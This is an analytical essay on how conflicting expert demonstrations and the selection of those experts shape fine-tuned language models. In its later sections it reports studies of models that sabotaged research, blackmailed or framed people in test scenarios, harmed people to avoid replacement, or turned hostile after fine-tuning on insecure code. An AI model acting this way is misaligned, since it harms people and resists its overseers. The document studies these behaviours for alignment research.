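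All the AI changes that maintainers reviewed for the main analysis in METR's study had passed the tests, but roughly half would still not have been merged, even after METR allowed for the 68% baseline. The newest model in the study dates from 2025, so this is weak evidence of how well current models write code, but it does show that passing the tests and satisfying a maintainer are different standards. Some of the rejected changes had poor style, but others broke other parts of the code or failed to fix the original problem, so the tests had missed functional errors too.

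Tests can also be too strict. METR took its tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that OpenAI created by filtering an older one. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* describes tests in the older benchmark that could reject correct solutions, and task descriptions that had several valid readings when the tests covered only one. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* explains that programmers often write tests to check one specific change, and those tests may not suit a different solution to the same problem. This seems to have been rare in METR's sample. Maintainers looked at failed changes for 27 problems and found a valid change for only one of those problems. Still, a test can settle a dispute only after someone has decided what the program should do.

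A developer building a code dataset can therefore run two programmers' answers and discard any that fail. If both pass, the developer still has to choose one, and the model will learn its style.

### Ethicists

Philosophers disagree more about ethical theory than about many particular cases. *Philosophers on Philosophy* (Bourget and Chalmers, 2023) reports a 2020 survey of 1,785 academic philosophers, 23% of those invited. One question was about the main ethical theories. Consequentialists judge an act by its results, deontologists by whether it respects duties and rights, and virtue ethicists by what a person of good character would do.

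Two other questions were about well-known thought experiments. In the trolley problem, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a side track, where it will kill one. In the footbridge case, the only way to save the five is to push a man off a bridge into the trolley's path.

| Question | Share who accept or lean toward each answer | Chance that two philosophers give the same answer |
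|---|---|---|
| Abortion in the first trimester | Permissible 81.7%, impermissible 13.1% | 68% |
| Capital punishment | Impermissible 75.1%, permissible 17.7% | 60% |
| Trolley problem | Switch 63.4%, don't switch 13.3% | 42% |
| Footbridge | Don't push 56.0%, push 22.0% | 36% |
| Eating animals | Meat is permissible 48.0%, vegetarianism 26.5%, veganism 18.4% | 33% |
| Ethical theory, one answer only | Virtue ethics 25.0%, consequentialism 21.4%, deontology 19.7% | 15% |

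The last column is calculated from the percentages, assuming that no two of the remaining answers match. This makes philosophers look more divided than they are, especially on theory, where about a third combined several theories or chose something else. In *Editors' thoughts*, Bourget and Chalmers accept a common complaint that the answers offered were often neither exclusive nor exhaustive. The sample includes philosophers of every kind, and only 358 listed normative ethics as a specialism. On eating animals, at least, these specialists were about as divided as respondents overall, with 48.7% leaning toward vegetarianism or veganism compared with 44.9% of the full sample.

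A philosopher's moral theory does not determine their answer to a case. Switching the trolley and pushing the man each kill one person to save five, yet nearly three times as many philosophers would switch as would push. More philosophers leaned toward consequentialism (30.6%, counting those who also accepted another theory) than would push the man, so at least some consequentialists must have declined to push or given a more complicated answer. A developer who recruited equal numbers from each school could not assume that the demonstrations would split equally.

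These divisions appear stable. Bourget and Chalmers compared the answers of philosophers who answered their survey in both 2009 and 2020, and found that most positions gained or lost less than 2 percentage points. But these are net changes, so if 50 philosophers abandoned consequentialism and 50 others adopted it, the comparison would show no change.

Experiments show that philosophers' judgments about individual cases can be much less steady. For *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (2012), Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman presented moral dilemmas in different orders to professional philosophers and to people without that training. The order shifted the philosophers' judgments about as much as everyone else's, and it also affected which general principles they later endorsed. In a 2015 follow-up, the effect was no smaller among philosophers who reported expertise on the issue or said they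 already had a stable opinion. Asking participants to stop and reflect did not reduce it either.

The order in which someone reads two dilemmas is no reason to judge either of them differently, so this part of the variation is inconsistency rather than disagreement between frameworks. This inconsistency is compatible with the survey, since a philosopher may hold the same theory for decades and still waver over how it applies to a case. Someone collecting ethical demonstrations could reduce the effect of order by giving each writer the prompts in a different random order. This wouldn't make any writer more consistent, but it would prevent a single order from biasing all of them in the same direction.

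### What philosophers' rubrics reveal

In *MoReBench*, Chiu, Lee and colleagues (2025) tried to measure the quality of moral reasoning without requiring a particular conclusion. They recruited 53 experts in moral philosophy, most of them with doctorates, to write rubrics for 1,000 dilemmas. One dilemma is whether to force yourself to eat an unappealing meal that a friend has cooked out of kindness. A second expert reviewed each rubric. The rubrics contain 23,018 criteria, such as whether an answer identifies a relevant consideration or explains a trade-off.

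Chiu and colleagues had experts write short essays on 30 of the dilemmas to check whether the rubrics favoured one side. Six experts wrote essays of deliberately low, medium and high quality, each defending a conclusion assigned at random. Five others wrote high-quality essays for the opposite conclusions. An AI judge scored all the essays against the rubrics. The high-quality essays on the two sides averaged 0.53 and 0.55, a difference that chance could easily explain.

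These essays are the closest thing to demonstrations in this evidence. They suggest that philosophers can share standards of good reasoning while defending opposite answers, although a test on 30 dilemmas could miss a modest bias. They don't show how often philosophers would choose opposite answers, because the researchers assigned the conclusions, much as a client does for a lawyer. The essays also scored well below the maximum of 1. Although experts wrote them to be excellent, they left out much of what other experts had asked for, partly because each had only about 500 words to meet 20 or more criteria.

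Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, argue that the rubrics themselves are often too narrow. Chiu and colleagues had told their experts to include only what most good answers would contain and not to tie a criterion to one line of argument. Zhu and Lazar had an AI model check 11,450 of the criteria against this rule, and it marked 44% as failing. After two models rewrote those criteria, the average score of 13 AI systems rose from 70.9 to 89.3.

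If that is right, many philosophers wrote their own way of arguing into the rubric, and a second philosopher approved it. This would fit the PRBench result, where experts readily approved criteria that they might not have written. But the 44% figure comes from an AI model, and Zhu and Lazar chose the strictest of the three they compared. Looser criteria are also easier to meet. All 13 systems, including two small ones, scored between 84 and 92 after the rewrite, so some of the new criteria may be too easy to distinguish a good answer from an adequate one.

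A direct measure of disagreement would compare rubrics that two philosophers wrote separately for the same dilemma. Neither MoReBench nor PRBench made this comparison. Chiu and colleagues had two experts independently judge whether AI answers met the criteria, and their agreement had a kappa of 0.75.

### What could settle a dispute

That 0.75 is higher than the 0.589 for experts in law and finance, and about twice the rough figure of 0.36 for the HealthBench physicians, who had a similar task. Agreement on whether an answer meets a criterion depends heavily on how clearly the criterion is worded, so these figures don't show that philosophers are more united about ethics than doctors are about medicine. The other figures are even harder to compare, since they come from highlighting words, merging code and choosing between theories.

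A more useful comparison is what each profession could do about a dispute once it had found one.

| Profession | A dispute they could settle | What could settle it | A dispute that might remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programmers | Does this change fix the bug? | A test | Is the code well designed? |
| Clinicians | Which treatment leads to fewer relapses? | Patients' later outcomes | How much risk is acceptable for the sake of a patient's wishes? |
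| Lawyers | Does this statute apply to the client? | A court with authority over the case | Did the court interpret the statute well? |
| Ethicists | Does this argument contradict itself? | Shared standards of reasoning | Should anyone push the man off the bridge? |

Tests are the quickest of these remedies, and a developer can run them before a demonstration enters the dataset. Outcomes take longer and are harder to interpret. If clinician A refers the distressed user to a hotline and the user recovers, nobody learns what would have happened if clinician B had kept them talking. Finding out would take a trial with many users, and the clinicians would still have to agree on what counts as success. Outcomes can also help with some disputes about software design, for instance if one version of a program needs far more repairs, but by then the model may have learned from both versions.

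In law and programming, an authority can end a dispute without convincing the losing side. A court's ruling establishes the law in its jurisdiction even if some of the judges dissented, and a maintainer can similarly impose a style on a project. Neither decision automatically applies in another country or project. If a dataset covers several jurisdictions or projects, the people writing its prompts need to specify which rules apply, or the model will learn conflicting answers to what looks like the same question.

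No court or experiment can settle for ethicists whether to push a man off a footbridge to stop a trolley from killing five people. Even so, 62% of the philosophers in Bourget and Chalmers's survey accepted or leaned toward moral realism, roughly the view that there are moral facts. But 70% also thought that two people with the same evidence can rationally disagree. A developer who waits for ethicists to settle such a question before writing the demonstration will probably never write it.

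## What a model learns from demonstrations that conflict

A developer who cannot settle a dispute between experts can train on all their answers, and many developers probably train on conflicting answers without noticing. On prompts like the ones the experts answered, the model learns to give each kind of answer about as often as it appears in the dataset. Its behaviour on other prompts is much harder to predict.

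### Why imitation reproduces the split

Suppose expert k wrote a share w_k of the demonstrations for prompt x and its close variants, and writes answer y with probability p_k(y|x). The answers in the dataset then follow the distribution

$$q(y \mid x) = \sum_k w_k \, p_k(y \mid x)$$

Supervised fine-tuning adjusts the model's own probabilities, π(y|x), to minimise the cross-entropy, which is the average of −log π(y|x) over the demonstrations. For a given prompt, this splits into two parts:

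$$-\sum_y q \log \pi \;=\; -\sum_y q \log q \;+\; \sum_y q \log \frac{q}{\pi}$$

The part with only q in it measures how varied the experts' answers are, and training cannot change it. The other part is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when π equals q and positive otherwise. The loss is therefore lowest when the model's probabilities match the mixture of experts:

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \sum_k w_k \, p_k(y \mid x)$$

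In the running example, A (refer at once), B (keep talking) and C (state that it is an AI) have shares of 50%, 30% and 20%. If each approach counts as a single answer, a model that matches those shares has a loss of 1.03. A model that assigns 98% probability to A and 1% to each of the others has a loss of 2.31, because its loss is lower on A's replies but much higher on B's and C's.

The weight w_k depends on how many demonstrations clinician k wrote, not on their competence, so the most prolific clinician has the most influence. If the developer pays per reply and B writes 150 replies instead of 30, the mixture becomes 23% A, 68% B and 9% C, even though no clinician has changed their mind.

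The derivation assumes plenty of data and a model flexible enough to fit it. A real model starts fine-tuning with tendencies from pretraining, and 100 demonstrations might not shift them all the way to the mixture. The result also depends on the model treating the variants of the message as similar. If it memorised each one separately, it would reproduce A's reply to one wording and B's reply to another, and the mixture would appear only on new messages.

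### Whole approaches and averages

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token depends on everything before it. A model trained on this mixture therefore tends to keep to one expert's style within a reply, rather than start in A's and finish in B's. Suppose half of A's replies and half of B's open with "I'm so sorry you're going through this", and none of C's do. Once the model has written those words, the odds that it will continue as A would rather than as B would are 25 to 15, or about 63% to 37%. If it next asks what happened the last time the user called a hotline, which B often asks and A almost never does, nearly all the probability shifts to continuations that B would write.

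A model that matched the mixture exactly would write only replies that one of the clinicians might have written. A real model can slip from one approach into another within a reply, but it has no general tendency to compromise between them. Two people who send the same message would often get replies that take different approaches, and neither would learn that another clinician would have answered differently.

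Systems that imitate continuous actions can behave very differently. Developers sometimes train a steering system, for example, to minimise the squared difference between its angle a and the angles a_k that human drivers chose. Setting the derivative of the loss to zero gives

$$a = \sum_k w_k \, a_k$$

which is the weighted mean. If 60% of drivers steer 20 degrees to the left of a tree and 40% steer 20 degrees to the right, the system steers 4 degrees to the left and hits the tree. A language model that learned from the same drivers' written instructions would say "left" 60% of the time and "right" 40% of the time. Either instruction would avoid the tree, provided that the model did not change its mind halfway.

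### How sampling changes the split

The model's probabilities are not always the rates that users see, because developers often adjust them when the model writes. The usual setting is the temperature, T, which changes each probability to

$$p_i' = \frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}$$

A temperature of 1 leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. Lower temperatures favour whatever is already most likely, and at zero the model always picks the most likely option. A temperature of 0.5 squares each probability before rescaling. If this applied to whole approaches, the split of 50, 30 and 20 would become about 66, 24 and 11.

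Real sampling sharpens each token's distribution separately, so the result also depends on how the experts word their answers. Suppose A's replies open with ten different words, each accounting for 5% of the dataset, while B's all open with one word and C's with another. At a temperature of 0.5, A's openings have a combined weight of 10 × 0.05² = 0.025, compared with 0.3² = 0.09 for B and 0.2² = 0.04 for C, so the most common approach in the dataset becomes the least likely to be sampled.

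| How the model samples | A: refer at once | B: keep talking | C: state that it is an AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 1 | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| Temperature 0.5, sharpening whole approaches | 66% | 24% | 11% |
| Temperature 0.5, sharpening token by token, with ten openings for A | 16% | 58% | 26% |
| Temperature 0, with ten openings for A | 0% | 100% | 0% |

The example is extreme, but a clinician who always writes from the same template could easily gain more influence this way than a larger group who write more freely. To measure the split, a developer has to sample replies at the temperature users will get and count how often each approach appears. Later training can narrow the range of replies further.

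### When the topic predicts the expert

The weights in the mixture can vary by prompt, so w_k(x) is more accurate notation. This matters when a developer assigns experts to different topics. Suppose A specialises in children and adolescents, so the developer sends A every message that mentions school and sends B those that mention a job. For a message about school, w_A is close to 1. The model learns to refer users who mention school and to keep talking to users who mention work.

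Neither clinician believes this. A would refer the office worker too, and B would keep talking to the pupil. The model has turned a disagreement between two people into a rule about users, and it will apply that rule where it makes no sense. A teacher who writes "I can't face school tomorrow" would probably get the reply that A wrote for teenagers. The whole dataset could still show the original split of 50, 30 and 20, even though hardly any user would encounter it.

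If experts write their own prompts, as the lawyers and finance professionals behind PRBench did, each expert may be identifiable from the prompt's spelling, length or choice of detail, as well as its topic. The association between prompt and expert is sometimes useful. When a French lawyer answers questions about French law, the topic predicts the expert and is also a good reason for the answer to differ.

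Models tie their behaviour to features that should not matter. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 in a fictional scenario where it could sabotage cancer research. The model misbehaved significantly more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. The name has no bearing on whether sabotage is wrong, but the researchers suspect that safety training had become attached to the character called Claude. That association did not come from assigning experts to topics, so it shows only that models can make such connections.

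Assigning prompts to experts at random would make the weights roughly equal across topics. The demonstrations would still conflict, but they would no longer contain a false link between topic and approach for the model to learn. A developer can also test a finished model by replacing "school" with "work" in otherwise identical messages and checking whether the mix of approaches changes.

### Demonstrations and a model's stances

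The best direct evidence that demonstrations shift a model's values comes from *Value Drifts* (2025), in which Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues fine-tuned four base models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, on two popular datasets. WildChat contains real conversations between users and an OpenAI chatbot, and Alpaca contains AI-generated tasks and answers. Neither dataset's creators set out to teach ethical or political views.

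At intervals during training, the researchers asked each model 550 questions on 11 topics, such as "Should we close the gates and stop immigration?" They sampled five answers to each question and had GPT-4o classify each answer as supporting, opposing or neutral towards the topic. Two of the researchers checked 100 classifications and agreed with 92%.

Training on WildChat raised the smallest Llama model's probability of giving a neutral answer on immigration by 0.38, and that probability was already statistically close to its peak after 9% of the training steps. Training on Alpaca raised the same model's probability of a neutral answer by only 0.01, but raised its probability of supporting immigration by 0.15. These shifts match the leanings of the datasets. Of the examples related to the test questions, 72.3% in WildChat were neutral and 67% in Alpaca were supportive.

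This is roughly what the mixture formula predicts, although the experiment does not test it precisely. The datasets also differ in size (about 256,000 training examples in WildChat and 47,000 in Alpaca) and in the kinds of prompts. A cleaner test would keep the prompts the same and change only the answers.

A model can also easily pick up values that nobody chose. In a sample of WildChat's neutral examples, 62% were closer to refusals than to balanced discussions, which Bhatia and colleagues trace to the chatbot that wrote them. A dataset of clinicians' replies could similarly teach caution that came from a hospital's legal department rather than from any clinician's view of good care.

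### Whether later training undoes the effect

After fine-tuning a model on demonstrations, developers usually train it on preferences between pairs of answers. Bhatia and colleagues found that this second stage "induces minimal to no value drift" with two standard preference datasets. Their figures for one of these, UltraFeedback, are less clear-cut. The table gives the change in the probability of a supportive answer under three common training algorithms.

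| Topic | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | +0.05 | +0.07 | +0.11 |
| Immigration | +0.11 | +0.02 | +0.18 |
| Climate change action | +0.20 | +0.01 | +0.27 |

A shift of 0.27 is hard to call minimal. On immigration, SimPO raised support slightly more than fine-tuning on Alpaca had. DPO looks stable in the table partly because it moved answers the other way, increasing opposition to immigration and to climate action by 0.10 each. These changes are all smaller than the 0.38 shift from WildChat, so the demonstrations probably had the larger effect overall, but later training changed that effect.

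In standard preference datasets, the two answers in a pair usually take a similar stance and differ mainly in style. To test the effect of a clear difference in stance, the researchers generated 9,453 pairs in which one answer supported a position and the other opposed it, then trained models to prefer one side. For the small Llama model already trained on WildChat, DPO raised support for immigration by 0.53 when the preferred answers supported it and raised opposition by 0.46 when they opposed it.

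Bhatia and colleagues say DPO moves a model only part of the way when the preferred stance conflicts with the one it learned earlier. That matches their results on immigration but not on abortion, where opposition rose by 0.90. PPO, which penalises the model for departing from its earlier behaviour, moved that model by at most 0.14 on any topic. For models that had learned from Alpaca, the reported PPO shifts reach 0.54. However, the paper gives identical figures for two different models, so at least one set must be wrong.

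When a developer's experts disagree, the people who compare answers may therefore matter as much as the people who write them. Suppose the demonstrations follow the split of 50, 30 and 20, and a panel of clinicians who think like B then chooses between pairs of replies. The panel could largely override the demonstrations if many pairs compare different approaches, but it will mostly affect the style if each pair contains two versions of the same approach.

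The experiment measured only whether an answer supports, opposes or stays neutral on a public issue. Clinicians A, B and C all support helping a suicidal person, so they would all get the same score on this test. They differ on how to weigh risk, trust and honesty about being an AI, and a model might learn those differences more slowly or less completely than it learns a stance on immigration.

### Effects on unrelated prompts

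The mixture formula covers only prompts like those in the dataset. Outside that range, a small, narrow set of demonstrations can have broad effects. Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models to answer programming requests with code that contained security flaws, and the models then gave hostile or harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), which builds on that work, the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. It did not appear when the code was secure, or when the insecure code was framed as educational.

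The educational framing matters because the flawed code alone was not enough to change the model's wider behaviour. Writing insecure code for someone who wants to study it suggests a helpful teacher, while giving it without warning to someone who asked for working code suggests malice or indifference. The model seems to have learned something about the kind of character who would give such an answer.

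In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI found the same effect well beyond programming. They used GPT-4o to generate 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, with correct and incorrect answers. They then fine-tuned separate copies of GPT-4o on each kind of answer and tested them on 44 questions from outside the training data. When asked for quick ways to make money, a model trained on bad car maintenance advice suggested robbing a bank. Models trained on correct advice showed no such change. Subtle errors had a slightly larger effect than obvious ones.

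To find out why, the researchers compared the models' internal activity before and after training using a sparse autoencoder, which separates this activity into features that people can often interpret. One feature, which they named the "toxic persona", normally responds to quotations from morally dubious characters. It became more active in all the misaligned models. Strengthening it in the original GPT-4o produced misaligned answers, and suppressing it in the fine-tuned models reduced them.

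Their explanation relies on the same loss function that produces the mixture. During pretraining, a model learns to imitate many kinds of character. A character who gives bad advice makes the bad answers in the dataset more probable, so fine-tuning lowers the loss by strengthening that character, including its other habits.

Wang and colleagues also trained models on 6,000 examples with varying proportions of good and bad answers, the closest their work comes to a dataset with conflicting demonstrations. Mild misalignment appeared when subtly incorrect health advice made up 25% of the examples, or when insecure code made up 75%. In both cases, the toxic persona feature became noticeably more active at only 5% bad answers, before any misalignment showed up in the tests.

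These results suggest that a minority's influence on unrelated prompts can differ from its share of the data. C's approach accounts for 20% of the replies to the distressed user, but it might barely affect how the model answers questions about tax, or it might make the model add disclaimers everywhere. Testing only the model's outputs could also miss a change that has already begun inside the model.

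The comparison with expert disagreement is loose, however, because all three clinicians' replies are defensible and well meant, unlike half-hearted or malicious advice. Nothing in this work suggests that mixing them would make a model hostile. If a framework does spread in the same way, it would more likely change the model's general character, with A's replies making it more cautious in other fields and B's making it more willing to engage.

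In preliminary tests, Wang and colleagues found that even harmless human-written datasets made GPT-4o mildly incoherent and misaligned after 5 to 10 steps of training. A few hundred good examples almost eliminated the misaligned answers caused by training on insecure code, even when the examples were about health rather than code. The order of training may therefore matter, since a small batch of demonstrations near the end can outweigh a much larger batch before it.

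### The same answer for different reasons

Anthropic's work on Claude is a more practical example of what demonstrations can and cannot teach. Kutasov and colleagues wanted to stop Claude Sonnet 4 from misbehaving in fictional scenarios where it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime. They had Claude generate thousands of similar scenarios and kept about 10,000 transcripts in which it did not misbehave.

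Fine-tuning on these demonstrations lowered the average rate of misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. The researchers then generated new transcripts with an added instruction that encouraged the model to think about its ethics, and removed the instruction before training. The actions in the new transcripts were equally good, but the answers explained more of the reasons behind them. Training on these transcripts lowered the rate to about 3%.

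An even more efficient dataset replaced these scenarios with conversations in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and Claude gave advice based on its constitution, Anthropic's account of how Claude should behave and why. It produced the same improvement with about 3 million tokens, compared with 85 million for the largest set of scenarios. Most of the benefit depended on a final step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit the constitution better. Without that step, the rate of misbehaviour was 19%.

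The advice dataset also improved behaviour on a separate, broader assessment. Training directly on scenarios like those in the test helped much less on that assessment, even though it lowered the test score. Similarly, a model trained on clinicians' replies about hotlines could handle messages about hotlines as intended while its judgment elsewhere hardly changed.

An explicit reason matters because the same demonstration can fit several frameworks. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Model Spec Midtraining* with two copies of a small Llama model. They first trained each copy on documents that explained a set of preferences about cheese. One copy's documents attributed the preferences to a belief in affordability, and the other's to a fondness for American culture. They then fine-tuned both copies on identical demonstrations, such as preferring cream cheese to Brie. Afterward,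 the first copy preferred cheaper options in art and transport, and the second took more pro-American positions on politics.

Experts can give the same answer for different reasons, which complicates what counts as agreement between them. Suppose experts A and C both tell a user to call a crisis line tonight. A does so because safety comes first, and C because an AI cannot tell whether the user is alone. Their demonstrations could be identical, so comparing the answers would show perfect agreement. But if another user mentions that a nurse is sitting beside them, C's reason is much weaker and A's is not. The shared demonstration does not show the model which expert to follow in that case.

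Li and colleagues found a similar benefit in more serious tests, where an AI agent could harm people to avoid being replaced. Training on documents that explained the intended values, and then on demonstrations, reduced misbehaviour from 68% to 5% in one Qwen model and from 54% to 7% in another. With demonstrations that included reasoning but no documents, the rates were 48% and 14%. Given enough demonstrations, though, one of the models did about as well without the documents.

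Asking experts to explain their answers would therefore give the model more to learn from, but it would not remove a conflict. A and B would give good explanations for incompatible replies, and the model would be trained on both. In the Anthropic experiments, every example followed a single constitution or specification, so the model never had to learn from conflicting sets of reasons.

### How far the effects reach and how long they last

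Researchers disagree about how much this carries over to new situations. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey's team also works at Anthropic, and the update appeared in December, seven months after *Teaching Claude Why*, so it seriously qualifies the earlier optimism.

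The two accounts are partly compatible. Kutasov and colleagues also found that most of their direct attempts generalised badly, and they presented the advice dataset as an exception worth explaining. They caution that their tests cover a limited set of failures and that they do not fully understand why their methods work.

A few thousand bad answers can change a model broadly, while good ones often have only a local effect. The loss function may explain the difference. An assistant that already gives decent advice finds good demonstrations fairly probable, so training on them should change its general character little. Bad advice is improbable for that assistant, and adopting a different character is an easy way to make it more probable. If this is right, the clinicians' replies would probably have narrow effects, because a well-trained assistant could plausibly have written any of them.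 But none of these studies tested that explanation on defensible answers.

The effects of training on values can also fade. In *Alignment midtraining for animals*, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) trained copies of a small Llama model to show more compassion for animals. A copy trained on about 3,000 documents scored 77% on their test, compared with 40% for a copy trained on questions and answers. The comparison is uneven because the documents contained about 27 times as much relevant text. The documents' advantage disappeared after further training on 5,000 unrelated examples.

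At Anthropic, the gains from training on documents and high-quality demonstrations survived later reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores on its own answers. That later training targeted harmlessness, so it may have reinforced the same values, whereas unrelated examples might have diluted them. A developer who trains a model on clinicians' demonstrations and then on thousands of coding tasks should check whether the demonstrations still influence the final model.

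None of these experiments took one group of experts and varied how the developer settled their disagreements. Bhatia and colleagues compared whole datasets, Wang and colleagues mixed good answers with bad ones, and the Anthropic studies taught values that someone had already chosen. A direct test would build several datasets from the same clinicians' replies, such as one with only clinician A's replies, one that follows the majority on each message, one that the clinicians revised after agreeing on a policy, and one with every reply. The researchers would train copies of the same model on each dataset, with the same prompts and number of examples.

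They would then need to test the copies on new messages from distressed users and on less similar questions, such as whether to help someone stop their medication without telling their doctor. Without such results, claims about how selection, averaging or adjudication affects a model's values are inferences. These inferences are fairly safe for prompts close to the dataset, where the mixture formula applies, and much less safe for other prompts.

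## Selecting the experts and the answers

A developer can settle a disagreement between experts without knowing about it, by choosing who writes the demonstrations and which of them to keep. This selection happens at several points, and each could favour clinician A, who immediately refers the distressed user to crisis help.

| Point of selection | What the developer chooses | How it could favour A |
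|---|---|---|
| Recruitment | Where to look for experts, and which credentials to require | Advertising only in hospitals with strict suicide protocols |
| Screening | The test that candidates must pass | Marking the test against answers that A would give |
| Assignment | Who writes the answer to each prompt | Sending A every message that mentions self-harm |
| Picking among answers | Which of several replies enters the dataset | Using a rubric that rewards early referral |
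| Dropping items | Which prompts to leave out | Removing messages in which the user refuses a referral |

None of these choices looks like a ruling on how to treat suicidal people, and the developer may not intend one.

### How OpenAI screened the InstructGPT writers

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022) gives an unusually detailed account of screening. For InstructGPT, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through the freelance site Upwork and the data company Scale AI. They wrote demonstrations for a dataset of about 13,000 prompts, although OpenAI did not recruit them as specialists in medicine or law.

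The researchers compared candidates on four criteria. They marked a set of texts as sensitive or not and measured how often each candidate agreed with them, then did the same with rankings of AI answers. They had candidates write answers to delicate prompts and scored the answers from 1 to 7. They also asked candidates which topics or cultural groups they felt able to judge sensitive speech about, because OpenAI could not legally hire by demographic group. They used rough cut-offs of 75% agreement and a writing score of 6, and made the final choice subjectively.

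Apart from the self-assessment, every criterion measured how closely a candidate's judgment matched the researchers'. Such a test removes careless candidates, but also careful ones who disagree with the researchers. Suppose a researcher who thinks like A sets 100 comparisons, 40 of which depend on when to refer someone to crisis help. A candidate who thinks like B agrees on the other 60 but on only 10 of these 40, scores 70%, and fails. If only 10 of the 100 comparisons depended on referral, the same candidate would score at least 90% and pass. A test of everyday questions therefore excludes few candidates for holding a rival framework, while a test of sensitive material, as OpenAI's partly was, can exclude many.

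The 75% cut-off was also demanding. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon et al., 2020), from an earlier OpenAI project, reports that researchers comparing summaries agreed with one another only 73% of the time, although they reached about 95% on comparisons they had discussed. If the InstructGPT comparisons were about as hard, some of the researchers might have scored below the cut-off when measured against a colleague's answers.

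Screening did not make the labellers agree with one another more often. Ouyang and colleagues hired a second group without the screening test, and its members agreed with one another 77.3% of the time, compared with 72.6% for the screened group. The unscreened labellers also preferred InstructGPT to its predecessor, GPT-3, about as strongly as the screened labellers did. The researchers then split the screened labellers into five groups and trained a model to predict preferences using data from four of them. It correctly predicted the fifth group's choices 69.6% of the time and the other four groups' choices 72.4% of the time.

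For everyday prompts, then, it probably mattered little which contractors OpenAI hired. These averages are much weaker evidence about contested prompts. Only about 7% of the prompts behind the preference data contained sensitive content, and about 1% asked for a moral judgment, so labellers could have disagreed sharply on those without changing the averages much.

Under the heading "Who are we aligning to?", Ouyang and colleagues named several influences besides the contractors, including the researchers, who wrote the instructions and answered questions about edge cases, and OpenAI's customers, who supplied many of the prompts. The paper does not claim that any of these groups is the right source of preferences. The instructions alone could change a demonstration. The researchers told contractors to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness when collecting training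 data, then reversed that order for the final evaluation. A contractor who followed both sets of instructions could have written an answer for training and then marked it down in the evaluation.

*Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of how developers set their models' values, found no further information of this kind for GPT-4 or the work that followed it.

### Recruiting professionals for GDPval

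OpenAI has published more about the experts behind *GDPval*, a benchmark that tests AI models on 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, including law and nursing (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025). Each task pairs a professional's request with a finished piece of work, much as a demonstration pairs a prompt with an answer, although GDPval is not training data.

The professionals needed at least four years' experience, and averaged 14. They also needed a record of recognition, promotion and management, and had to pass a video interview, a background check, a training course and a quiz. OpenAI accepted fewer than 10% of the applicants for the full set of tasks. These requirements probably keep out incompetent people. They also favour people whom employers have promoted, so a clinician who thinks like B and works alone for a small outreach charity might not qualify.

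Each occupation had at least five experts. If a developer drew five clinicians at random from a profession split 50, 30 and 20 percent between the approaches of A, B and C, the panel would include all three approaches only about half the time. About a third of the time (0.8⁵ = 33%), it would include nobody who takes C's approach.

The choice of reviewers narrowed the selection further. The researchers first read all the tasks themselves and promoted experts who consistently wrote good ones to reviewer. The most skilled reviewers became lead reviewers, who identified and trained others. A researcher's idea of good work can pass down such a chain without anyone writing it out. Another expert from the same occupation also checked that each task was representative of the work. This check makes sense for a benchmark of typical tasks, but in a demonstration dataset it could remove sound minority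 practice.

Even with all this care, hiring experienced professionals did not guarantee close agreement. When graders from the relevant occupation compared pieces of work without knowing who or what had produced them, they agreed about 71% of the time, on a measure that gives half credit when one grader declares a tie and the other picks a winner. The InstructGPT contractors agreed at a similar rate, but the two figures are not strictly comparable because these tasks were far harder (one comparison took over an hour on average).

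### When a model writes the demonstrations

A developer might not ask an expert to write anything. For Beam, a large model from Reflection, the developers had an earlier version of the model attempt coding, science and office tasks, and kept the attempts that passed checks for correctness and quality. For questions about long documents, they sampled several answers from an open-weights model, which anyone can download, and kept the highest-scoring answer if it cleared a threshold, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report*. An AI judge scored the open-ended answers against rubrics, some of them written by people. People also wrote some of the demonstrations that teach Beam what it is, but that whole category makes up only 0.48% of the examples used to fine-tune the model for alignment.

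Expertise can still enter such a dataset through the choice of model, filter and rubric. A model trained on cautious answers will tend to write cautious demonstrations for its successor. Reflection's filters removed conversations in which the model guessed at live information instead of admitting that it could not look it up. For short factual questions, the team built a set in which about two-thirds of the responses decline to answer and a third are correct, because the initial model rarely declined and later training could not reward declining if the model never did it. The team chose that ratio to meet the needs of training, without a recommendation from a panel of experts.

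The rubric may have the largest effect, because picking the best of several answers exaggerates small preferences. Suppose a model already answers the distressed user in the proportions 50, 30 and 20, and a rubric awards one extra point for stating that the reply comes from an AI. If the replies are otherwise equal, C's approach wins whenever it appears at least once among N samples. The chance of that is

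$$1 - (1 - 0.2)^N$$

| Replies sampled per prompt | Share of chosen replies that follow C |
|---|---|
| 1 | 20% |
| 4 | 59% |
| 8 | 83% |
| 16 | 97% |

A rubric also scores other differences between real replies, so the shift would usually be smaller. But a criterion its author considered minor could still make the least common approach the dominant one.

Selecting answers by rubric can even exclude the kind that experts write. In *ClinConsensus*, physicians answered 285 of the benchmark's cases, and other physicians scored the answers against the 30 criteria for each case. The average answer met about 10 of the 30, or 34%. On the full benchmark, 11 AI models met between 40% and 52% of the criteria. The comparison is uneven because an AI judge, though a strict one, scored the models. A developer who selected demonstrations by rubric score would probably keep many of the AI answers and discard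 the physicians'. The dataset would then include what physicians put on a checklist but not their sense of what to leave out of a reply.

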